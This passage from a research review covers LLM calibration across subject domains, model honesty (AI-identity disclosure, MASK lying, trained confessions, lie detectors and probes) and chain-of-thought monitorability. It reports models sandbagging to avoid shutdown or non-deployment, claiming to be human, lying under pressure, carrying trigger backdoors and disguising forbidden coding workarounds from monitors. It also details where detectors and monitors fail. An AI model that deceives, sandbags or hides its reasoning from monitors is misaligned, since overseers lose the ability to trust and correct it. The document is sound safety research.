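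In version 2, Cacioli leaves out the answers for which the model gave no confidence, and the AUROC on the remaining 518 is 0.800. The corrected sample is still skewed, because the share of answers left out ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall. The sample now contains only two formal reasoning errors, so the model's score in that subject depends on them.

How well a model's confidence tracks its errors also depends on how the model is asked. Twenty of the 33 models took a separate test of 524 questions, which asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Their ability to separate right from wrong answers on that test had a rank correlation of 0.00 with the same ability measured by stated confidence on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, so its withdrawals are useless as a warning, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.769. Three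 Gemma 3 models passed a validity check on the keep-or-withdraw test, but their stated confidence on MMLU had AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.565, where 0.5 is chance.

The two tests differ in both their questions and their answer format, so it is unclear which difference matters more. Either way, a domain that is weak under one probe is not necessarily weak under another. Cacioli recommends naming the probe and the task whenever a model shows no signal.

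### Science in trivia questions

Cacioli's other study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses token probabilities instead of stated confidence, and open trivia questions instead of multiple choice. Cacioli gave 8,000 questions from two datasets to four small open models at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 224,000 answers. The breakdown by subject covers only one dataset, TriviaQA, at one of those levels.

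The measure here is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes. It is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness, and 1 if confidence settles the matter completely. The corrected version of July 2026 gives these values:

| Subject | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Base | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
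| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

All four models' confidence tracks their errors least well in science and technology, though Gemma's is almost as weak in geography. The drop from other subjects varies widely by model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's confidence is less than half as informative about science as about sports, while the base version's is only slightly less informative about science.

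Unlike some other claims, this result has survived two major corrections. Cacioli first replaced the original measure, the M-ratio, because it does not suit open questions. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey from July 2026, still cites the M-ratio results as "early evidence" that self-monitoring is domain-specific. Cacioli then corrected the marking errors described earlier, and the claim that less accurate models have more informative confidence no longer held. The claim that arts and literature is every model's best subject also failed once the breakdown included pop culture and sports.

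A further check by hand found that 18.4% of the answers the corrected program rejected were in fact right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Cacioli does not break the rate down by subject. If the program rejects correct answers more often in science than elsewhere, part of the science deficit comes from marking errors.

### A 47-point gap within one model

Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, reports a much larger contrast. In April 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of eight models on one confidence task (88 out of 100) and lowest on another (41). The first task has 24 questions, such as how many stations the New York subway has. The second has 12 factual questions, such as who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics. Flash reported 100% confidence on eleven of the twelve and 95% on the other, but the marking program counted four of its answers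 as wrong.

The 47-point gap is hard to interpret because the two scores measure different things. The first comes from the correlation between confidence and correctness, so a model whose confidence was uncorrelated with correctness would score 50. The second is based on the Brier score, with deductions of up to 30 points if confidence varies too little. Without those deductions, Flash would have scored 60, and the gap would be 28 points. Oliveira set the thresholds for the deductions after seeing the data, but the gap stayed between 30 and 56 points under nine other plausible settings.

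At least one of the four answers counted as errors was correct. Flash named the three Nobel laureates but included a middle initial that was missing from the answer key.

The reliability figures are poor too. When 69 people answered a sample of the questions, their agreement passed Oliveira's threshold of 0.25 on only one of the five tasks, the 12-question task. It scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 24-question task scored 0.02.

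Flash's confidence was informative on one set of questions and nearly constant on another. A system that referred answers with less than 80% confidence to a person would not have referred any of the twelve. But the first task asked for confidence from 1 to 10 and the second from 0 to 100, so the difference may be due to the scale as well as the questions.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

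In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (May 2026), Moran and Whiting argue that discrimination mostly reflects a sense of which questions are hard, and that models largely share this sense. The studies discussed so far treat discrimination as a sign that a model knows something about its own answers. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2, whether they could answer each question in six test sets.

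The models ranked factual questions in much the same order of difficulty and differed mainly in how hard a question had to seem before they said no. Moran and Whiting then checked whether a model's own judgement predicted its success better than the average judgement of all the models, and found that it did not. For Claude 3 Haiku on general-knowledge questions, the model's own judgement had an AUROC of 0.622, even when averaged over 20 attempts, compared with 0.750 for the group's average judgement. The group's average did better in six of seven such comparisons and tied in the seventh.

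Moran and Whiting also compared models in pairs. If model A says it can answer a question and model B says it can't, A should do better on that question. This was barely true on general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.037, and the effect vanished among models of similar accuracy. Mathematics appeared to be an exception, but when they read the responses, they found that many of the reasoning models had solved the problem when asked only whether they could.

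Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, reworded competition mathematics problems in seven ways and measured how often a model's answers disagreed. On two problem sets, disagreement had rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.56 with the share of other models that failed the problem. Among problems the model itself had solved, the correlations were still 0.42 and 0.55. A model's answers may therefore vary because of something that causes other models to fail, even when the model itself solves the problem.

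If Moran and Whiting are right, a low AUROC in formal reasoning would mean that the difficulty of those questions is hard to see from the outside, and it would be weak evidence about any particular model. That would fit the atlas, which has a stable average ordering but unstable individual profiles. But the small number of errors explains the unstable profiles just as well.

One result in the atlas also partly supports the objection. The overall AUROC rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Cacioli looked at the 80 questions that Opus 4.1 had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. Opus 4.5's confidence was about 8 points lower on the questions it still got wrong, which Cacioli reads as better monitoring. But its confidence also fell by about 8 points on the questions it now got right. This looks more like a better sense of which questions are hard than of which answers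 are wrong.

The improvement from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B (0.565 to 0.771) had a different cause. The newer model corrected 83% of the older one's confident errors, and its confidence in the remaining errors hardly changed.

The objection has a limit that matters for selective prediction. Moran and Whiting asked for a yes or no before the model answered, whereas the atlas asked for a confidence figure along with the answer. Once a model has answered, it has more information to use, such as whether the answer looks odd. The earlier result that Llama's confidence in one-word answers remained reliable in unfamiliar domains also suggests that confidence reflects some information beyond the question itself. Even confidence that reflects only the difficulty models share is useful for deciding which questions a person should check, though it is much less useful for choosing which of two models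 to believe.

### Can a model name the subjects it is bad at?

A model could be unable to identify which of its individual answers are wrong and still correctly rate itself as, for example, worse at physics than at biology. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October by asking 18 models to estimate their own accuracy in 20 MMLU subjects. Each model's score was 1 minus the average gap between its estimated and actual accuracy.

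GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.858 for its estimates of its own accuracy, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.316 because it underestimated its accuracy by an average of 68 percentage points. But once the researchers removed each model's overall bias, the remaining error was nearly the same, at 0.106 and 0.103. The headline scores didn't show that the two models were about equally good at telling their better subjects from their worse ones.

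A good score can mislead because an estimate can score well even if it is the same for every subject. Yin and colleagues also estimated each model's accuracy from the feedback of simulated users. For 14 of the 18 models, giving every subject the same overall average beat four methods that estimated each subject separately.

The researchers also used results on four questions per subject to predict results on the next four. Separate figures for each subject predicted better than the overall average in two of six set-ups, and the models' own estimates did so in one. Four questions are too few to estimate accuracy in a subject, so this test is weak evidence about whether longer records would help.

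### Models released since mid-2026

The most detailed results for a newer model come from medicine. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol once on each of three medical tests in late September, with and without reasoning:

| Test | Accuracy with reasoning | ECE with reasoning | AUROC with reasoning | AUROC without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination questions (MetaMedQA) | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 0.818 |
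| Research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.732 | 0.786 |
| Difficult diagnoses (DiagnosisArena) | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.768 | 0.728 |

With reasoning, the model discriminated best on the examination questions, where its calibration was worst. Its AUROC was lowest on research abstracts when it used reasoning and on diagnoses when it did not. Chance could account for some of these small differences, but they are a reason not to rank domains from a single setting.

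A model with an AUROC of 0.8 can also make many confident errors. On the examination questions, GPT-6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 180 of its 237 wrong answers. It gave that much confidence to 93% of all its answers, so discarding answers below 90% would have removed only 57 of the errors.

Law is in the atlas's strongest group, but a model's confidence can still fail to track its errors there when the questions change. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) reports a 1,000-question pilot in which GPT-6 Luna had to pick the correct legal holding, meaning the point of law that a court decided. When none of the options was correct and the model should have abstained, it picked one anyway 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its ECE was 0.29. A confidence threshold of 0.90 removed many of these wrong picks, so the scores were still somewhat informative, but finding such a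 threshold requires questions with known answers.

In biology, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026) compares forecasts from three sources of experimental data. After recalibration, one classifier's Brier score ranged from 0.144 on the easiest source to 0.203 on the hardest. The Brier score also depends on how predictable the outcomes are, so the classifier's probabilities were not necessarily less trustworthy on the hardest source.

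Some newer models' confidence scores vary too little to distinguish many of their answers in any subject. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of question answering by AI agents, found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence score between 90 and 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of scores. Across models from six developers, 120 of 167 wrong answers had confidence scores above 80.

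A test can also be too easy to show whether a model's confidence tracks its errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot from August, GPT-5.5 answered all 108 multiple-choice questions correctly, so its AUROC was undefined because there were no errors to compare with the right answers. The older GPT-5 scored 0.919 and GPT-5 nano 0.644. As models improve, tests such as MMLU will become less useful for identifying subjects where confidence tracks errors poorly.

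There is also some evidence against large differences between domains. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (September 2026) tested five models on three sets of questions of increasing specialisation. Accuracy fell as the questions became more specialised, but discrimination stayed about the same. However, the comparison uses the best confidence method for each model and dataset, so it could leave out a method that failed in one domain. An operator who has to use one method for everything could not choose the best one for each domain. Most of the models were also small, and the one large commercial model, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025.

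None of these studies covers as wide a range of subjects as the atlas. It is unknown whether formal reasoning and natural science still come last for models released since mid-2026.

### Why formal reasoning might be harder to monitor

Cacioli suggests that a question about law or medicine often depends on a specific fact, and that a model's internal state may differ depending on whether it has the fact. On a formal problem, a model can instead go wrong through a series of steps that each look plausible. This is a hypothesis, since the atlas did not examine the models' internal states.

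In research mathematics, one model greatly overestimated its chances of solving open problems. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed 13 unsuitable ones. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it settled only 9, or 10%. The researchers found that it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. On one problem it had given a 90% chance, it got as far as a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

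Even so, the model tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to settle. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, against 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, several based on the same method, the true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they do not show how well it could judge a finished proof.

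*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on four kinds of question and found that nearly all were accurate and well calibrated on multi-step calculations. Calibration was worst on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. These results don't necessarily contradict the idea that formal work is hard to monitor, because a model can be well calibrated on easy calculations and still have poor discrimination, as in the example of the imaginary Model A.

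In the atlas, formal reasoning is harder to monitor on average, but not equally so for every model. It was the best of the six groups for DeepSeek V3.1, at 0.797 on 24 errors. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.812 in formal reasoning, although on only nine errors.

The prompt may partly explain this. It did not ask for any working, so models that do not reason by default had to answer formal problems almost immediately and then rate an answer they had not checked. Reasoning might help, but if a model judges its chances by solving the problem, as many did in Moran and Whiting's mathematics test, the same wrong step could produce both the wrong answer and the confidence in it.

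## Does honesty hold up equally across subjects and situations?

A model's honesty can depend heavily on the situation. In one set of tests, when users asked directly, models admitted to being AI about 72% of the time while collecting information for an organisation, but only 17% of the time in online dating scenarios. Researchers have published much less about differences between subjects. External detectors of models' lies also tend to work on some kinds of lie and fail on others.

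### Admitting ignorance

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of whether models say so when they don't know a fact. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience*, it has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. Another model marks each response as correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). The counts give two scores:

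$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right, including those where it abstained or gave a partly correct answer.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are usually right. In November 2025, GPT-5's rate was 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku's was 26%, but GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Haiku only 16%. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Haiku about 22. Excluding partly correct answers, 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong. The index penalises wrong answers more directly, but a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36. The highest score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus.

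Hallucination rates differ widely among recent models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether Gemini 4 Argon guesses as rarely about law as about software.

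In the 2025 results, no model was the most reliable in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but 7th in science, engineering and mathematics.

These rankings help people choose a model for a subject, but they don't show where a given model is worst, because Jackson and colleagues rescale the scores within each domain. The index also combines knowledge with willingness to abstain, so a model could rank low in health because it knows less about health, even if it guesses no more often there. Outsiders can't easily check this themselves, since Artificial Analysis has released only a tenth of the questions, which Jackson and colleagues warn are too few for reliable results by domain.

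### Saying what the model believes

The MASK benchmark, described earlier, tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The pressure comes in six types of scenario:

| Scenario type | What the model faces |
|---|---|
| Known facts | A role in which a false answer about a well-documented fact would help |
| Situation-provided facts | Private facts in the prompt, and encouragement to tell the user something else |
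| Doubling down | A question about a falsehood the model has already told |
| Fabricated statistics | A task in which invented or altered figures would help |
| Continuations | A draft containing falsehoods, with a request to continue it |
| Disinformation | A request to write misinformation |

Ren and colleagues report that, averaged over all the models they tested, none of the six types accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies or of the honest answers. But this doesn't show that each model was equally honest in all six. If one model lies mostly about statistics and another mostly when continuing a draft, the average can look even.

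A single run also understates how many scenarios can make a model lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the items in one run, but lied at least once on 42.1% of them across ten runs.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between situations across 12 settings, some of them based on MASK. Every model lied in more than 76% of the sandbagging scenarios, in which a model hides an ability or performs badly on purpose. In the sycophancy scenarios, which test whether a model abandons its own view to agree with a mistaken user, lie rates stayed below about 32%. Some of this gap comes from how strongly each scenario pressures the model to lie. In one sandbagging scenario, the prompt tells a chess-playing model that its developers will shut it down and delete it if it plays too well.

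The UK AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* (June 2026) covers a single fact that any current model should know, namely that it is an AI. The researchers asked 784 people how they would find out whether they were talking to a machine, and collected 3,152 replies. They then gave 17 text models and 6 speech models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, without any instruction about revealing what they were. The main results use only direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?"

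Overall, 44.7% of the responses admitted to being AI, 35.0% claimed to be human, and 20.3% were evasive or unclear. The estimated rates of admission varied widely:

| Comparison | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text models | Mistral Large, 8% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 92% |
| Speech models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10% | GPT-Audio, 57% |
| Situations, in text | Dating, 17% | Information collection, 72% |
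| Languages, in text | Mandarin, 30% | Hindi, 45% |
| Languages, in speech | Mandarin, 14% | French, 45% |

There is good evidence that honesty differs between situations, because the researchers asked the models the same direct questions in every scenario. The dating result is particularly worrying because people were also less likely to ask directly in that scenario, perhaps because they feared offending a real match.

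The differences between languages are less certain. Each language had its own set of questions, and the gaps varied greatly from model to model. Language accounted for only about 1% of the variation in text and 3% in speech, and *RealityTest* does not treat the language differences as a robust finding. But the gap between French and Mandarin speech is large enough to be worth checking with the same questions in both languages.

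All four models tested in both text and speech disclosed less often in speech, by 1 to 10 percentage points. The written and spoken questions differed, so speech may not be the cause.

The wording of the question affected whether models admitted to being AI more than the choice of model did. Wording accounted for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for the model. With the least effective questions, even Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted to being AI only about 40% of the time. A single instruction could also suppress disclosure. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was AI nearly 90% of the time when it had no assigned role, but less than 5% of the time when its prompt included "Never say you are AI."

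### Reporting misconduct

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a way to train models to report their own misconduct. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. During training, another model grades the confession only for honesty, and this grade does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

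OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on cases designed to provoke misconduct. It reports an average rate of missed admissions of 4.4%, defined as the probability that the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess. By that definition, 4.4% is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that go unreported could be much higher. For example, if the model broke an instruction in 20% of cases, it would have failed to report 22% of its violations.

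According to OpenAI, almost all the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. This suggests the model rarely hid anything deliberately, but it also means confessions are least useful for errors the model doesn't detect.

A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, January 2026), compares confessions before and after a newer training run. After training, a model that had misbehaved was generally more likely to admit that this had caused it to fail an objective. But the results varied significantly between tests, and such admissions appeared to become rarer on a sandbagging test. The prompt in that test states that the developers won't deploy the model if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose.

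Barak and colleagues read the missed cases and found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Such a confession still warns an overseer that the answers are wrong, but without the motive, the overseer could mistake deliberate failure for a lack of ability.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving asked Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about whether it had hidden goals, had been trained in concealment or gamed evaluations. It falsely confessed on 17–27% of the questions in three datasets, although nobody had trained it to behave in these ways.

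Hopkins and colleagues asked models whether they had lied, without giving them any special training. Qwen3-235B separated its lies from its honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. Models generally did better when asked whether another AI had lied, possibly because a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

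### Detecting lies from outside

If a model's own reports fail in some situations, an overseer might use a separate lie detector instead. Some detectors are language models that read the conversation. Others are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains seven kinds of lie, along with honest responses, from four open models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one of its settings, in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a question from a user with a harmful purpose. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes another, in which a specially trained model answers wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a man's first name. According to Hopkins and colleagues, the benchmark's main result is that detectors fail to generalise across types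 of lie.

They found the same failure when they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies. On the types of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types, it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. The detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. For example, training on cases in which a model denied that it could draw with text characters helped detect deliberately bad play at chess. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging.

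How well a lie detector works can also depend on how the model came to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on models that lied because of a prompt and on 13 models they had trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly passed. Guessing at random would score 0.5. The three detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on trained lies.

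The fourth detector, a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning, still scored 0.82 on trained lies. But the researchers had selected training examples in which that reasoning revealed what the tested model was hiding, so the test favoured this detector.

Probes can also rate true statements as more likely to be lies than false ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. In the basic test, the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could do well just by recognising the prompt. A harder version placed both answers after the character's prompt.

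Three further tests each separated truth from something that often accompanies it. In one, the true answer was the less likely one. In another, it contradicted what a character believed. In the third, it broke an instruction. For example, the model was told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the true answer, 13, was in round brackets and the false answer, 11, was in square ones.

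The table shows AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for a new probe and the five earlier ones with the best averages:

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | True answer unlikely | True answer contradicts character | True answer breaks instruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
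| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Cundy DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Zou RepE | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

Cundy DolusChat scored at least 0.90 on both role-play tests but only 0.03 on the last test, so it almost always rated the true answer there as the lie. The new probe was trained on examples in which the instructions conflicted with the truth, so its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising. Its role-play results are better evidence, and they stayed at or above 0.90 on two other models.

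Probes may generalise better to lies about new subjects than to new kinds of lie. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a format, and the probe may have learned to detect that instead of deception.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that some signals of truth inside a model may apply broadly while others are specific to one domain. It also cites earlier work in which training probes on more than 40 varied datasets made them reliable across tasks. By contrast, Hopkins and colleagues found that training their detectors on several kinds of lie together didn't help them detect new kinds.

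Another option is to use a different probe for each kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The researchers chose the probe for each kind after seeing the results, so an overseer could expect the full gain only if it knew what kind of deception to look for.

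### Are some cases just harder or mislabelled?

Some of the variation comes from uncertain labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their examples, about 25% of the labels changed. The lie rate for sycophancy dropped considerably because many answers that seemed to follow the user's opinion had probably changed at random. *Did you lie?* also reports labelling errors in the part of Liars' Bench in which models respond to users with harmful aims.

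Random labelling errors can't explain the whole drop in detection, though. If 25% of the labels in a balanced test were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.75, which is about what the detectors scored on unfamiliar lies. But they scored 0.95 on familiar lies with labels from the same process, so random errors must have been much rarer than 25%. Consistent errors within one type of lie are more plausible, because a detector could learn them along with the lies and then fail on other types.

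Some false statements in these tests may not be lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues found only limited evidence that most existing models trained to deceive hold the beliefs their statements supposedly contradict. Even in their own models, which they checked for such beliefs, their Did-You-Lie probe failed when one hidden behaviour came from training but worked when the same behaviour came from a prompt.

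Whether a model is lying when it role-plays depends even more on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's claims as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. If a model in character isn't lying, though, a probe that follows the character's beliefs may be working correctly.

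However, that defence doesn't explain Did-You-Lie's score of 0.33 when both answers followed the same prompt. The questions and answers were the same as in the test where it scored 0.90, so they hadn't become harder. The probe also scored 0.99 when the truth contradicted a character's private belief, so its output didn't just reflect what the character believed. It scored 0.14 when the true answer to a sum, such as 7 + 6 = 13, broke a formatting instruction, even though the correct answer was not in dispute.

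## In which tasks does a model's written reasoning fail to show what it did?

A model's chain of thought tends to be least informative when something can influence the answer without the model having to reason about it, such as a patient's opinion in a health question. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was generally harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In several tasks the gap mostly closed when the model wrote more, but it remained in one set of health questions and a test of destructive actions.

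### How the tests produce a score

As described earlier, an intervention test requires the monitor to flag only as many answers as the change to the input must have caused. If a hint raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 80%, that is three quarters of the hinted answers. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be how often the model gives the answer with and without the hint, and let $f$ be the share of the hinted answers that the monitor attributes to the hint. The adjusted true positive rate is

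$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{f}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

In the example, $R$ is 0.75. A monitor that attributes 45% of the answers to the hint scores 0.45/0.75 = 0.6, and one that attributes 75% or more scores 1. This scoring is lenient, because the hint may also have influenced some answers that the model could have reached without it.

An outcome-property test needs no such correction, because a grader checks the output itself.

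Intervention tests can also be too easy. Yan and Hewitt (2026) point out in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that the reasoning often mentions the hint, so a monitor can succeed just by matching that mention to the input.

To score an intervention test, Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. They use 60% of the runs to decide whether the change had a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. If they used the same runs for both, chance variation could both qualify a problem for the test and exaggerate the effect. They then combine the problems' scores into one score for each environment, a test setting with its own tasks and its own question for the monitor. OpenAI averages the environment scores to get the aggregate score.

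That average can change because an environment drops out. OpenAI withholds intervention results when too few problems show an effect, and other results when the behaviour occurs fewer than three times. In the training run where noise had produced an apparent fall, for example, the test for deliberate underperformance had too few usable problems from about step 600 onwards. Suppose four environments score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, for an average of 0.65. If the fourth no longer has enough cases to report, the average rises to 0.8, even if the model's reasoning is no more informative.

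### Where GPT-6 Astra's scores fell

Guan, Wang and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the leading models among the earlier ones in OpenAI's suite were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

OpenAI compared three monitors on Astra. One was given only the chain of thought, one only the actions and final answers, and one everything. The chain-of-thought monitor's average score was lower for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. The monitor model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which might follow its own style of reasoning more easily.

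Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and it scored lower in almost every environment. OpenAI then compared chains of thought of similar length. This is how the environments it discusses came out when both models wrote at greater length:

| Environment | Astra compared with Sol | OpenAI's explanation |
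|---|---|---|
| Destructive Actions | Still lower | The reasoning gives what looks like an independent rationale |
| Health Queries: Patient Opinion | Still lower | The same |
| Health Queries: Missing Evidence | Gap largely closes | Astra's short reasoning left out or weakened the evidence |
| ShadeArena (harmful side tasks) | Gap largely closes | The same |
| Impossible Coding Tasks | Gap closes, and Astra scores slightly higher | Sol's reasoning set off more false alarms |
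| Confirmation Consent | Slightly higher | Few cases, and disagreements between monitor and grader |

OpenAI doesn't regard the two higher scores as real improvements. It mainly discusses the differences between the models and doesn't name any environment where both stayed near a perfect score.

The average therefore combines two problems that need different fixes. More reasoning effort might restore much of the evidence in ShadeArena, but it would probably not be enough for the questions with a patient's opinion. On those questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on other grounds.

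Results in the coding environment fall in between. When both models wrote only a little, Astra still scored lower, partly because it tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. Sol more often wrote explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI notes that Astra's wording isn't necessarily deliberate concealment, but it still makes the workaround harder for the monitor to detect.

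Matching by length may also be imperfect. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three small models to reason in fewer words, any loss of monitorability tracked how much the reasoning had shrunk from the original model's, not its absolute length. If the same is true of large models, 1,000 tokens from a model that compresses its reasoning may not be equivalent to 1,000 tokens from one that doesn't.

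Which environments look weak also depends on what the monitor can see. Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's about the influence of a patient's opinion, but its final answers cited that opinion more often. On these questions, a monitor reading only the reasoning would report a decline from Sol to Astra, while one reading only the answers would report an improvement. On average, Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and answers, but lower at most lengths when it saw everything.

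Some of the gains on actions and answers are also doubtful. In Confirmation Consent at medium effort, Sol's lower score came mostly from two cases the monitor missed. A difference like this should count for less than a consistent one, but averaging over environments can give them equal weight.

### Law, knowledge and other kinds of question

OpenAI's environments differ in many ways besides subject. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) cover subjects more directly, with eight sets of questions. They tested small open looped models, which pass information through the same layers several times before writing each token. This allows more computation between tokens, which might leave less for the model to write down. Astra reportedly has a looped design too.

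The eight sets contain two kinds of hint:

| Hint | Subjects and number of questions |
|---|---|
| A condition that the model should take into account | Law (100), knowledge (100), preference (108) |
| The correct answer, presented as the user's guess | Logic (50), health (65), engineering (100), safety (150), science (192) |

Any difference between law and science could come from the kind of hint rather than the subject. A condition that bears on a legal judgement belongs in the model's written reasoning. But if the model works out a science answer that happens to match the user's guess, the guess may not be relevant enough to mention.

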